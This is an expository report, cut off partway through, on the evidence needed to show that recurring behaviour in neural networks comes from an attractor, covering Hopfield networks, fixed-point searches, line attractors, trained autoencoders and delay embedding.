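# What evidence shows that recurring behaviour in a neural network comes from an attractor

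## What an attractor is, and why recurrence alone does not show one

In a dynamical system, which changes over time under a fixed rule, an attractor is a set of states that the system approaches from nearby starting points and then does not leave. The standard example is a marble in a bowl, which settles at the bottom wherever it is released and rolls back if nudged up the side. Neuroscientists use the idea to explain how a group of nerve cells can hold a pattern of activity after the stimulus has gone. Researchers who study artificial neural networks apply it to behaviour ranging from small networks storing a single number to chatbots ending up on the same few subjects in self-play, a conversation between two copies of the same model.

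These researchers first observe recurrence, meaning that a network, or several separate runs of it, keeps returning to the same or a similar output, topic or pattern of internal activity. An attractor would explain this, but so would several mundane causes, some of which produce quicker and more regular returns than an attractor does.

### States, basins and the main kinds of attractor

A system's state is everything about it at one moment that, together with the update rule and any input or noise, determines what comes next. The update rule is the function that turns one state into the next, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t)$ when there is neither input nor noise, and a trajectory is the sequence of states that the rule produces from a given start. The marble's state must include its velocity as well as its position, because a marble crossing the bottom of the bowl at speed will be somewhere else a moment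 later, while one lying still there will not. Someone who recorded only their positions at the bottom would count both as having come to rest.

Mathematicians have never settled on one definition of an attractor. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, reviewed the definitions in use since the 1950s, found "no agreement as to the most useful definition", and added his own. This report uses the definition that suits experiments best, which comes from *Attraction and Repulsion*, a chapter of lecture notes revised in 2001. It sets three conditions on a set of states $A$. First, the update rule maps $A$ to itself, $f(A) = A$, which makes $A$ an invariant set. Second, states that start close enough to $A$ stay close to it. Third, every state in some neighbourhood of $A$ approaches $A$ over time. (The notes call this an "attracting set" and reserve "attractor" for stricter notions, one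 of which would exclude the line attractors described below.) Hogan and Sternad (2013), in *Dynamic primitives in the control of locomotion*, use only the first and third conditions, and note that this definition is practical because an experiment can check whether a pattern re-emerges after a small disturbance.

Milnor's own definition drops the middle condition. In one of his examples, each point on a circle is given by its angle $\theta$ and moves according to the rule $f(\theta) = \theta + 1 - \cos\theta$. Every point converges to zero, so Milnor counts zero as an attractor. It is not one under the three conditions above, because a point that starts slightly past zero moves away and travels round the whole circle before returning from the other side. An experimenter who nudged the system equally slightly in the other direction would see it settle straight back.

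In mathematics, the word "attractor" only describes where typical trajectories go and does not imply that anything pulls them there. A footnote in *Attraction and Repulsion* mentions evolutionary biologists who objected to the word because they thought it implied a hidden agency steering evolution.

The basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that end up at a given attractor. *Dynamical systems, attractors, and neural circuits* (Miller, 2016) gives an example with two model nerve cells, each of which strongly excites itself. Without input, the pair can settle into three states: both cells silent, or either one firing at 100 spikes a second while the other is silent. If the second cell is silent, the first cell's rate falls to zero when it starts at 40 spikes a second and climbs to 100 when it starts at 60. The border between these two basins is at 50. A rate of exactly 50 is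 also a fixed point, meaning that the update rule leaves it unchanged, but it is unstable because the smallest push sends the rate to zero or 100.

Stable and unstable fixed points can be distinguished using the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the state changes the next state. Close to a fixed point, a displacement along a direction with eigenvalue 0.9 shrinks by a tenth at every step, and one along a direction with eigenvalue 1.1 grows by a tenth. If all the eigenvalues have magnitude less than 1, the fixed point is an attractor. This test requires the system's equations and the location of the fixed point, which is usually found by a numerical search. In systems with many variables, saddles are common. These are fixed points with some directions along which displacements shrink and others along which they grow. Miller warns that activity can approach a saddle as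 if it were an attractor, linger there, and then move away along the unstable direction.

An attractor can contain more than one state. A limit cycle is a closed loop of states that nearby trajectories approach (in discrete time, a stable periodic cycle). A push off the loop dies away, though it may leave the system slightly ahead of or behind its original timing. A line attractor is a continuous line of resting states. The system returns to the line after a push off it but stays where it lands after a push along it, so a network can use the line to store a quantity such as a position. In Miller's two-cell version, the line exists only for carefully tuned connection strengths. Random disturbances along the line also add up, so the variance of the system's location on it grows in proportion to time. A chaotic attractor draws trajectories into a bounded region where they then diverge, so two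 runs with almost identical starts soon behave differently, though both stay in the region.

A claim that a system came back after a push therefore has to say whether it returned to a state, a loop, a row of states or a region. The wiring alone is not enough to tell which, because Miller's cells with three separate resting states and his line attractor have the same connections and differ only in the strength of those connections. He adds that many closely packed point attractors can look like a line attractor.

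### Returning without attraction

Poincaré's recurrence theorem (1890) applies to systems that move within a bounded space under a rule that preserves volume, as a frictionless mechanical system does. Almost every state of such a system returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This happens because a small patch of states keeps its volume as the rule moves it. If the patch never overlapped its earlier positions, it would need new space at every step, and a bounded space would eventually run out. Some of the patch must therefore land where the patch has been before, and a further argument extends this to almost every state in it.

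Volume preservation, which forces these returns, also rules out attraction. An attractor gathers a whole neighbourhood of states into an ever smaller volume around itself, which a volume-preserving rule cannot do. Milnor notes that under such a rule any attractor, even by his broad definition, coincides with the set of states it attracts, apart from a set of zero volume, so it draws in almost no states from outside. His example is a rotation of the circle. A hand on a dial that advances by the same irrational fraction of a turn at each step will repeatedly return arbitrarily close to its starting angle, but if it is pushed ten degrees forward, it will always stay ten degrees ahead of where it would have been.

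A trajectory can keep returning close to a point that repels its neighbours. One example is the rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part, applied repeatedly. Zero stays at zero, but nearby numbers move away from it; for example, 0.01 goes to 0.02, then 0.04, then 0.08. *Attraction and Repulsion* points out that most trajectories nevertheless return to every neighbourhood of zero infinitely often. Numbers just below 1 also count as close to zero, because the interval wraps around into a circle. Someone who logged each visit to within 0.01 of zero would therefore make an entry every fifty steps on average, and could mistake zero for an attractor.

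A deterministic rule run on a computer also produces recurrence, because the computer has a finite number of states. The rule must eventually repeat a state, and from then on it exactly repeats everything that followed. Finding this loop does not show whether neighbouring states join it.

### Two chains with the same favourite topic

Most of the networks in dispute are noisy, which makes the simple definition hard to apply. If noise can knock the system out of any region smaller than the whole space, no such region is invariant, so none qualifies as an attractor. A stationary distribution, the long-run share of time that a random process spends in each state, is a weak substitute because every process with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities has at least one. If every state can lead to every other and the process has no fixed period, it has exactly one and converges to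 it from any start, as repeated flips of a fair coin do. A metastable state is a state or region that the system stays in for a long time but eventually leaves, and noise can turn an attractor into one. Miller describes circuits in which fluctuations move the activity from one stable point to another, and finds the most compelling evidence in ambiguous pictures such as the Necker cube, a line drawing that viewers see in two alternating ways while the lines stay the same.

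Finding that a system is usually in one state does little to prove that the state is an attractor. Suppose a conversation has two possible topics, X and Y, and the next topic depends at most on the present one. In chain A, the next topic is X with probability 0.9, whatever the present topic. In chain B, each topic tends to continue. X is followed by X with probability 0.99, and Y is followed by X with probability 0.09.

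| | Chain A | Chain B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of X after X | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Chance of X after Y | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Long-run share of turns on X | 90% | 90% |
| Mean gap from one turn on X to the next | 1.1 turns | 1.1 turns |
| Mean unbroken stay on X | 10 turns | 100 turns |
| Mean return to X after a push to Y | 1.1 turns | 11 turns |
| Second eigenvalue | 0 | 0.9 |

Counting how often each conversation was on X, or measuring the average time from one turn on X to the next, would not distinguish A from B, but the second eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities does. The table always has 1 as an eigenvalue, so with only two states the other is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) minus 1. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Algorithms* (Randall and Shantanam, 2010) uses this shortcut on a different chain. The second eigenvalue is 0.9 + 0.1 − 1 = 0 for A and 0.99 + 0.91 − 1 = 0.9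 for B. It measures how slowly the effect of the starting state fades. After $t$ turns, a run that began on X is more likely to be on X than a run that began on Y, and the difference in probability is the second eigenvalue raised to the power $t$. That difference is gone after one turn in A, but in B it is still 0.35 after ten turns and 0.12 after twenty.

If both conversations are pushed onto Y, A returns to X about ten times faster than B. A returns quickly because it draws each topic with the same odds whatever the current topic is, so its speed is not evidence of a stronger attractor. Return after a push cannot by itself rule out a constant bias, and a very fast return should raise suspicion of one. In B each topic sustains itself, X for about 100 turns and Y for about 11, so X is clearly metastable and Y more weakly so. Neither is an attractor in the strict sense, because the chain leaves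 both.

If we remove the randomness from chain A, so that X follows whatever came before, X meets all three conditions of the definition, with eigenvalue 0 and the whole space as its basin. It is then reasonable to call X an attractor, but doing so explains nothing beyond the fact that the output is always X. Researchers who offer an attractor as an explanation usually mean that the network's present state helps keep it in that state, and that is the claim that needs evidence.

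The example also gives a baseline needed for any push experiment on a random system. In both A and B, two undisturbed runs from the same start will, in the long run, be on different topics 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) because of random sampling alone. This rate is the stochastic floor. If 18% of the pushed runs end on a different topic from their unpushed counterparts, the push has had no detectable lasting effect.

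### What counts as the state of a language model

A language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The text available to it at that moment is its context. Researchers look for a state in two places.

One place to look for an attractor is inside the computation of a single token. The model passes its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, through a stack of layers. One can treat depth as time, so that the activations after layer 10 are the state and layer 11 is the update rule. But each layer ordinarily has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step, and the stack soon ends. The state can hardly settle at a fixed point of a rule that the model applies only once. This objection does not apply to models that run the same layers repeatedly.

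The other place where dynamics can occur is the text. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) describes the model itself as a stateless map, meaning that the same context always gives the same probabilities. Dynamics appear when a program feeds each new token back in. If the model's input is a sliding window of fixed length, the window is the state, the model and the window shift together form the update rule, and random sampling is the noise. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) uses the same construction for simpler $n$-gram models, which predict each token from the $n-1$ tokens before it. Appending the new token and dropping the oldest turns the contexts into a Markov chain (a random process whose next state depends only on the present one), which has a unique stationary distribution under the conditions given above for finite chains.

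In most chatbot conversations, however, the context only grows. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), which applies control theory to prompting, calls this "shift-and-grow". Because the context gets longer with every token, it never returns to an earlier state, so it has no fixed points or cycles. Even a model that repeats one sentence forever is in a new state each time, with one more copy of the sentence in its context, and the probability of repeating it again may change with each copy.

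*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) treats contexts shorter than the full window as transient states, which the chain passes through and never revisits. The chain enters the states covered by its stationary distribution only once the window is full, and a larger window means it takes more steps to get near that distribution. A conversation that fits inside the window stays in the transient states, so the stationary distribution does not describe it. No one could estimate that distribution by counting contexts either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 allow more than $10^{4600}$ of them.

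A claim that a language model converges has to name the quantity that converges, such as the last twenty tokens, the topic assigned by a classifier, the distance between successive answers, or the activations in a particular layer. *When control meets large language models* (2026) defines the state as the whole token sequence and uses a separate "readout map" to return the last few tokens. A readout is usually not a state because it leaves out information that affects what happens next, as the marble's position leaves out its speed. Two conversations on the same topic can continue differently because their histories differ. A topic can settle while the text keeps changing, and it can later change because of something said forty turns earlier.

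### Rival explanations, and tests that separate them

The first explanation to rule out is chance. If a researcher sorts outputs into ten topics, two unrelated runs will agree at least one time in ten on average, and with a loose enough measure of similarity or enough runs, something will always recur. Researchers can estimate how often a pattern would appear anyway by using a null model, a simpler process without the claimed attractor. If the null model draws topics evenly, a result that beats it shows only that the network prefers some topics. A stricter null model keeps the observed topic frequencies but shuffles the order of the turns, so it also accounts for constant bias. Shuffling a long record of chain B would cut the average stay on X from about 100 turns to about 10, whereas shuffling chain A would not change the average.

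A constant input can also hold a network's activity steady. Miller shows this with two small circuits. In one, an applied current raises the firing rates to a new steady level, and they fall back as soon as the current stops. In the other, a brief pulse switches a cell on, and it keeps firing afterwards. Both circuits are at a stable fixed point while the current flows, but the first stays there only because of the current. The test is whether the activity persists once the input is removed. This is hard to test in a chatbot because the opening instructions stay in the context at every turn, where they can act much like Miller's steady current, and deleting them changes the state that the experimenter wanted to leave alone.

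In a short experiment, a slow transient is hard to distinguish from a resting state. A displacement that shrinks by 1% per step, for example, takes 69 steps to halve. In chain B, 74% of thirty-turn runs that start on X never leave it. Longer runs help, as does starting from widely different states, because a network that hasn't finished moving will usually still show where it began. Convergence from different starts is not enough to show an attractor, though, because a constant bias or a shared input would also produce it.

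Then there is the method of analysis. Neuroscientists sometimes infer an oscillation from a peak in the power spectrum, and Miller points out that irregular switching between states, or chaos, can produce such a peak with no true oscillator behind it. Hidden Markov models, a standard tool for finding states in recordings of nerve cells, start from the assumption that there are discrete states to find. The error can go the other way as well, because an average over many trials blurs switches that happen at different moments into one steady level. A sensible precaution is to run the whole analysis on data from a null model and see whether the attractors appear there too. (Training can install a bias as easily as an attractor, so tracing a habit to its training data answers a different question.)

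The remaining test is perturbation, in which an experimenter pushes the system out of a state and records whether it returns, how fast, and from how far. The distance is the measurement that experimenters most often have reason to regret omitting. Miller's cell returned to silence from 40 spikes a second, but from 60 it rose to 100 and stayed there, with no input in either case. A constant bias has no such boundary, because the odds at the next step are the same after a small push as after a large one, and an unchanging input cannot by itself explain two different resting states. A system that returns after a small push but not after a large one is therefore better evidence for a basin than any number of successful returns. If there is only one attractor and no boundary to find, the evidence has to come from the return itself, which should take several steps and depend on the size of the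 push. In a language model, the push is normally inserted text that remains in the context, so a failure to return may mean only that the push has never ended.

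## Small recurrent networks whose equations are known

In a recurrent network, the activity at one step feeds into the next. When the network is small and researchers have all its weights, they can set it to any state, switch off the input and compute what follows. They know the network's state and can check whether an input was holding it there. Attractors are easier to demonstrate in these networks than in a chatbot or an animal, although some of the best-known examples are only approximate attractors.

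### Hopfield's energy function

*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) proposed a model of memory made of $N$ units, each either on ($V_i = 1$) or off ($V_i = 0$). The connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$ has strength $T_{ij}$. The units update one at a time, in random order. Each unit adds up the strengths of its connections from units that are on, then switches on if the total is positive and off if it is negative.

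If the connections are symmetric ($T_{ij} = T_{ji}$), one can assign every state an energy:

$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} T_{ij} V_i V_j$$

When unit $i$ changes by $\Delta V_i$, the energy changes by

$$\Delta E = -\Delta V_i \sum_{j \neq i} T_{ij} V_j$$

The sum on the right is the total that the unit has just computed. If it is positive, the unit can only switch on, so $\Delta V_i = 1$ and the energy falls. If it is negative, the unit can only switch off, and the energy also falls. Since every change lowers the energy, the network can never return to a state it has left, and since there are only $2^N$ states, the changes must eventually stop. This proves, without running the network, that it settles from every possible start. Any recurrence must therefore be across separate runs, which can reach the same end state.

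To store a pattern, Hopfield added 1 to the connection strength $T_{ij}$ if units $i$ and $j$ had the same value in the pattern and subtracted 1 if they differed. Each unit in a stored pattern then receives input that tends to keep its value unchanged, plus noise from the other patterns. In a network of 100 units, five random patterns were almost always stable. With fifteen patterns, about half ended up with fewer than five wrong units and the rest drifted far from the stored pattern, so Hopfield put the practical limit at about $0.15N$ patterns for a network of $N$ units.

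A stable pattern might still have a tiny basin, so Hopfield also measured basin size. He stored five patterns in a network of 30 units and started it from randomly altered copies of them. The network reached the nearest pattern more than 90% of the time when the starting state differed from it in five units or fewer. When they differed in twelve units, it did so 20% of the time, twice the rate expected by chance.

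From entirely random starts, about 85% of runs ended in stored patterns or their mirror images (which this rule also makes stable), and 5% ended very close to one. The other 10% ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning", which researchers now call spurious attractors. They are spurious only in the sense that Hopfield did not mean to store them. The energy argument applies to them too, and an observer who saw only the end states could not tell which ones he had stored.

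The proof holds only if the connections are symmetric. When Hopfield gave 30 units random asymmetric connections, most runs still reached one of two or three end states, but some fell into a two-state cycle and others wandered chaotically within a small region. Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, review current uses of the energy picture, including models of how cells become specialised. But training seldom produces symmetric connections, so most trained networks need another method.

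### Searching for fixed points

One could simply run a trained network until it settles. This finds stable fixed points but misses saddles, which often lie on the boundaries between basins. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a search that finds both. They wrote it for continuous time, and *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a review, gives the version for a network that moves in steps from $h$ to $F(h)$:

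1. Remove the input or hold it constant, so that the update rule stays the same.
2. Define $q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert F(h) - h \rVert^2$, half the squared distance that the state would move in one step. It is zero only at a fixed point.
3. Pick many starting states, usually from the network's activity during its task, and from each one adjust $h$ numerically to make $q$ as small as possible.
4. Keep the solutions with $q$ below a chosen cut-off and merge duplicates.
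5. Compute the Jacobian at each solution and use its eigenvalues to tell stable fixed points from saddles.

The last step works like a perturbation test with very small pushes in every direction at once, but it doesn't show how far the basin extends.

A single unit that feeds back onto itself can show the method. Suppose its value $x$ becomes $\tanh(2x)$ at the next step, where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. The fixed points are 0 and about ±0.96. With one variable, the Jacobian is the slope of the function, $2(1 - \tanh^2(2x))$. At 0 the slope is 2, so small displacements double at each step and the point is unstable. At ±0.96 the slope is about 0.17, so small displacements shrink by about five-sixths at each step and both points are stable.

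If the unit starts at 0.1, it moves to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94 and settles near 0.96. If it starts at −0.1, it settles near −0.96. Zero is therefore the boundary between the two basins, and the unit comes to rest there only if it starts there. However, a search that moves steadily downhill on $q$ goes from 0.1 to 0, and it reaches 0.96 only if it starts above about 0.44.

Sussillo and Barak applied the search to a network of 1,000 units they had trained to store three bits. Each of three inputs occasionally delivered a brief pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse until the next one. They ran the search from 600 starting states and found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction, and two had four unstable directions.

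They then gradually increased the strength of a pulse that should flip one bit. Stronger pulses carried the network closer to a saddle, until it crossed over and settled in the other memory. A constant bias would not produce such a boundary, and the pulses were too brief to hold the network in either memory. This kind of structure also doesn't seem to depend on a particular training run. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, networks trained on the same task have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points.

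### A line that keeps score

A network that has to store a quantity, rather than a few bits, needs something closer to a line attractor. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues found one in networks that read reviews word by word and label them positive or negative. They trained four types of recurrent network on each of three datasets: 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 reviews from Yelp, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews. Their main example is an LSTM trained on the Yelp reviews. An LSTM is a type of recurrent network with gates that control how much of the old state carries over.

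When they set this network to states it had visited during testing and cut off the input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps. The search found about 500 approximate fixed points for each type of network, and they lay along a curve. At each point, nearly all the eigenvalues indicated rapid decay, but a few were close to 1. They converted each eigenvalue $\lambda$ into a time constant, $\tau = |1/\ln|\lambda||$, which for a stable direction is the number of tokens over which a displacement shrinks to 37% of its size. The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two about 100. An average Yelp review is about 175 words long. Over 175 tokens, a displacement along the slowest direction would keep about 84% of its size, and one along the next two about 17%.

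So the network quickly returns to the curve but barely moves along it, as an approximate line attractor should. But the time constants alone do not show whether states on the curve slowly move together or apart, because the formula takes an absolute value and gives a time constant of 1,000 tokens for eigenvalues of both 0.999 and 1.001.

A network could have such a curve without using it for the task, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured how each word moves the state and how much of that movement lasts. The slow direction ran along the curve. Positive words pushed the state one way along this direction, negative words pushed it the other way, and neutral words had little effect, so the network was in effect keeping a running score of positive and negative words. The curve also lined up with the readout weights, which convert the final state into a label.

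The null model for the alignment was a set of random directions, which is easy to beat because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. The stronger evidence is that nearly every combination of network type and dataset had the same arrangement. One exception was the plain recurrent network trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation.

If these networks mostly compute a running score, a classifier that ignores word order should do almost as well. Such a classifier scored 93.4% on Yelp, against 95.1% for the LSTM, and beat all four networks on IMDB. But a running score alone doesn't explain how a network handles phrases like "not bad", where one word changes the effect of another. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied a toy task in which "extremely" affects only the next word and "not"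 affects the next four. The trained network again had a line of slow points with one eigenvalue near 1. The effects of the two modifiers appeared in other directions and soon died away, so the line holds the score while part of the computation happens in transients.

*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes how the line for two labels generally becomes a shape with $N-1$ dimensions for $N$ labels, such as a triangle for three.

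### When a fixed point is only slow

A numerical search rarely brings $q$ to exactly zero, so researchers have to choose how small a value to accept. Sussillo and Barak set a tolerance of $10^{-30}$ for the three-bit network but accepted points with $q$ up to $10^{-4}$ in another task. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used $10^{-8}$ and saw similar results with other values. *JEDI* (2026), which infers the dynamics of neural activity from data, used $10^{-15}$ for a trained network and $10^{-9}$ for recordings from the motor cortex. Papers define $q$ with different constant factors, but these account for very little of this range.

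The choice can make a single fixed point look like a line attractor. Suppose the single unit follows $\tanh(x)$ instead of $\tanh(2x)$. Its only fixed point is 0, and it approaches 0 from every starting value. Close to 0, it moves by only about $x^3/3$ per step. With a cut-off of $10^{-8}$, a search that stopped as soon as it met the cut-off would accept any value between about −0.075 and 0.075, and the slope at all of them is between 0.994 and 1. A plot of the results would show what looked like a short row of resting states. A unit that starts at 0.075 needs about 800 steps to get halfway to 0, so a fifty-step run would do little to reveal the mistake.

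Sussillo and Barak deliberately accepted slow points as well as true fixed points. They trained a network of 100 units to report the average of the last two input pulses, which requires storing two numbers. A perfect solution would be a plane of fixed points, but they found a sheet of slow points containing only two true fixed points. The state drifted along the sheet when they ran the network from points on it for 1,000 seconds, much longer than a normal trial of about 30 seconds.

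More recent work finds the same structure in other supposed line attractors. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) re-examined a network that makes decisions according to context, in which earlier researchers had identified a line attractor. For one range of inputs, the line consists of two stable fixed points, an unstable one, and the paths that connect them. *A Differential Manifold Perspective and Universality Analysis of Continuous Attractors* (2025) gives an example in which the state moves quickly to a surface, then slowly along a curve, and settles near a single point.

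Calling these curves attractors is still defensible. The decision network's curve as a whole maps to itself, and nearby states move toward it. But the curve cannot store a quantity exactly, because states drift along it.

### Lines that a 1% change destroys

Even a network built with an exact line attractor would lose it after almost any change to its weights. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, show this with two units that inhibit each other:

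$$\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 + [1 - x_2]_+ \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -x_2 + [1 - x_1]_+$$

The brackets replace negative values with zero. The network is at rest in every state with $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ and neither unit negative. In continuous time, eigenvalues are rates of growth or decay. Here they are 0 along the line of resting states and −2 across it, so the network doesn't move after a small displacement along the line, while a displacement across it decays.

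Suppose that both inhibitory connections weaken by 1%, to 0.99. The eigenvalue along the line becomes −0.01, and states that previously rested anywhere on the line now drift to a single attractor at its centre, where the two units are equally active. If the connections instead strengthen by 1%, the eigenvalue becomes 0.01 and the central point becomes a saddle. The state then drifts to one of two attractors, in each of which one unit is fully active and the other silent.

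Ságodi and colleagues found the same for a ring. They made small random changes to the weights of a six-unit model of how fruit flies track their heading, and the ring of resting states broke up into between two and twelve separate fixed points. Because the connections in a brain fluctuate constantly, some neuroscientists doubt that exact line or ring attractors can exist in animals.

An animal or a network only has to remember something for as long as the task lasts. In the weakened pair of units, the difference between $x_1$ and $x_2$ carries the stored value and shrinks by 1% per unit of time, so it loses about 10% over ten units of time and 63% over a hundred. Disturbances off the line die away about 200 times faster. A test lasting only ten units of time would find the memory slightly inaccurate but otherwise normal.

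Ságodi and colleagues support this reply with a theorem from the 1970s. If the line is bounded and attracts strongly from the sides, a small enough change to the update rule leaves an attracting curve close to the original, and the state moves slowly along it. They also prove a converse, that if the fastest movement along such a curve is $\eta$, some change to the rule no larger than $\eta$ would make the curve an exact continuous attractor. This maximum speed therefore measures how far the network is from having an exact continuous attractor.

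Some researchers now report this speed. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) trained networks to remember a location and later direct an eye movement to it. The top speed along the slow curve was between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-4}$, and the same kind of structure appeared with different random seeds and network sizes. At a speed of $10^{-3}$, the state can drift by at most 0.1 in a hundred units of the model's time.

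Sussillo and Barak had tested the same point experimentally by adding random noise to the weights of their averaging network. The output drifted more and $q$ rose at all the slow points, but the sheet stayed in roughly the same place and the mean squared error stayed below 0.01. The fragility objection therefore doesn't rule out a claim of an approximate line attractor, so long as the claim states a duration. Stating one, as in "the network holds this value for 200 tokens", also allows a longer run to refute the claim, which is usually not possible with "the network has a line attractor".

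### Fixed points that the search misses

A search can also miss fixed points. *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks* (2022) reports that its search was more likely to find those close to the origin. It suggests counting how many attempts it takes to find each new fixed point. This number rises steeply as the search runs out of new ones, and the shape of the curve gives an estimate of the total number of fixed points.

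Using only a few starting states makes the problem worse. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) used six for each rhythm: the network's average activity and five random perturbations of it with a standard deviation of 0.01. These may be enough to find a fixed point near the average activity, but they could easily miss a second attractor elsewhere.

Fixed points can be calculated exactly in networks where each unit's response is made of straight-line pieces. The state space then divides into regions within which the update rule is linear, and each region can be solved for its fixed point. There may be far too many regions to check, so *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023) uses a shortcut called SCYFI. It solves one region and, if the solution lies outside that region, moves to the region that contains it. This search can keep returning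 to the same regions. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) tested an approximate method of this kind on a 128-unit network with 17 fixed points, and it did not find them all. The 2024 paper's own method is guaranteed to find every fixed point, but only in networks whose connections have a simple, low-rank structure.

If the search misses a fixed point, the results for the ones it found still hold, because each has its own Jacobian. But the omission undermines any claim about the total number of attractors, such as that a network has only one or exactly eight.

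### Attractors that training creates

Hopfield wrote the attractors into his network by hand. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, showed that ordinary training can produce them too. They trained autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input, and made them overparameterised, with enough weights to fit the training data almost perfectly. An autoencoder normally runs once, but they fed each output back in as the next input, which makes it a dynamical system.

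One autoencoder learned to reproduce 500 small photographs with an error below $10^{-8}$, making each photograph effectively a fixed point. Every eigenvalue of the Jacobian at each photograph had a magnitude below 1, so all 500 photographs were attractors. Repeated passes through the network restored damaged photographs far more often than chance, even when the damage covered half the image, though some ended up as a different training photograph. The researchers found no spurious attractors in this network when they started from 40,000 unseen photographs and 20,000 images of random noise, but they did find some in other networks.

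One might suspect that this is just another way of saying that the network had learned its data. But fitting the data makes each example a fixed point and leaves open whether the fixed point is stable. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove this for a network with one hidden layer and a single training example. If $\phi$ is the function that each hidden unit applies and $v$ is its input weight (the same for all units), the largest eigenvalue at the example is

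$$\lambda = \frac{v\,\phi'(v)}{\phi(v)}$$

For the sigmoid function $\phi(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$, gradient descent from their chosen starting weights reaches $v \approx 0.93$, which gives $\lambda \approx 0.26$, so the example is an attractor. Setting $v = -2$ gives $\lambda \approx -1.76$, so the example repels nearby inputs. With suitable output weights, both networks reproduce the example perfectly. Training could have ended at either solution, and the example became an attractor because gradient descent reached the first one.

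The proof does not extend to many training examples, where the evidence is experimental and depends on details such as the network's depth. Networks 512 units wide, trained on 100 handwritten digits, stored none of them as attractors with one layer, 49 with sixteen layers and 99 with thirty-one. *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders* (2020) analysed very wide networks and found that, with several examples, whether they become attractors depends on the size of the input vectors. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to map each frame of a 389-frame film to the next. The network stored all the frames as a limit cycle and reproduced the film when started from pure noise.

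A trained autoencoder's attractors can differ from its training examples. In *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025) studied the loop inside the autoencoder's compressed code, the short list of numbers that represents each image. Among 30 autoencoders, those with the shortest codes had attractors that closely resembled training images. The resemblance was weaker in autoencoders with longer codes, which also reconstructed new images better.

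*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) does something similar with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. It repeatedly adds noise to an image and has the model remove it. If the noise erases the image completely, each cycle produces a new image independently of the last, so an image that appears often is no more an attractor than topic X was in chain A. If the noise erases only part of the image, what remains can influence the next one. Moderate noise led the cycles to memorised logos and web templates, and stronger noise led them to richer memorised images. The amount of noise is the size of the push, so surviving more noise is stronger evidence that an image is an attractor.

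Attributing an attractor to training also requires knowing how the network behaved beforehand. Fumero and colleagues found that every starting point in their untrained autoencoder converged to a single attractor, and that the number of attractors grew during training. Training determined how many attractors there were and where they lay.

*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) found the same for the Continuous Thought Machine, an image classifier that updates an internal state over a series of ticks. At every fixed point of the trained model, the largest eigenvalue had a magnitude below 1, with a median of 0.15. The median in an untrained model was 0.05, so eigenvalues below 1 come with the architecture and are not evidence of learning. The state does not settle at a fixed point, because the model's memory changes at every tick and moves the point, leaving the state about one tick behind.

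## Attractors reported from climate and brain recordings that noise could explain

Researchers studying the Earth's climate or the human brain have often had no equations to work from, only a recording of one quantity. In the 1980s, several groups used new methods from chaos theory to infer attractors from such recordings. These methods work on many chaotic systems, but they can give the same results for random noise. Researchers have recently begun to apply them to language models.

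### Rebuilding a state from one signal

One position of the marble is not its whole state, but two positions a moment apart also give information about its velocity. Delay embedding extends this idea. From a recorded series $x(t)$, one builds vectors of $M$ values separated by a delay $\tau$:

$$\mathbf{x}(t) = \big(x(t),\; x(t+\tau),\; \ldots,\; x(t+(M-1)\tau)\big)$$

The mathematician Floris Takens proved in 1981 that, for almost any choice of measurement, these vectors trace a faithful copy of the system's motion if $M$ is more than twice the dimension of the space in which the system moves. The theorem assumes a deterministic system and noise-free measurements, so it guarantees nothing about vectors built in the same way from random numbers.

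The next step is to estimate the dimension of the set that the vectors occupy. Grassberger and Procaccia's method, published in 1983, uses the correlation integral, which is the share of pairs of points that lie closer together than a distance $r$:

$$C(r) = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \Theta\big(r - \lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{x}_j \rVert\big)$$

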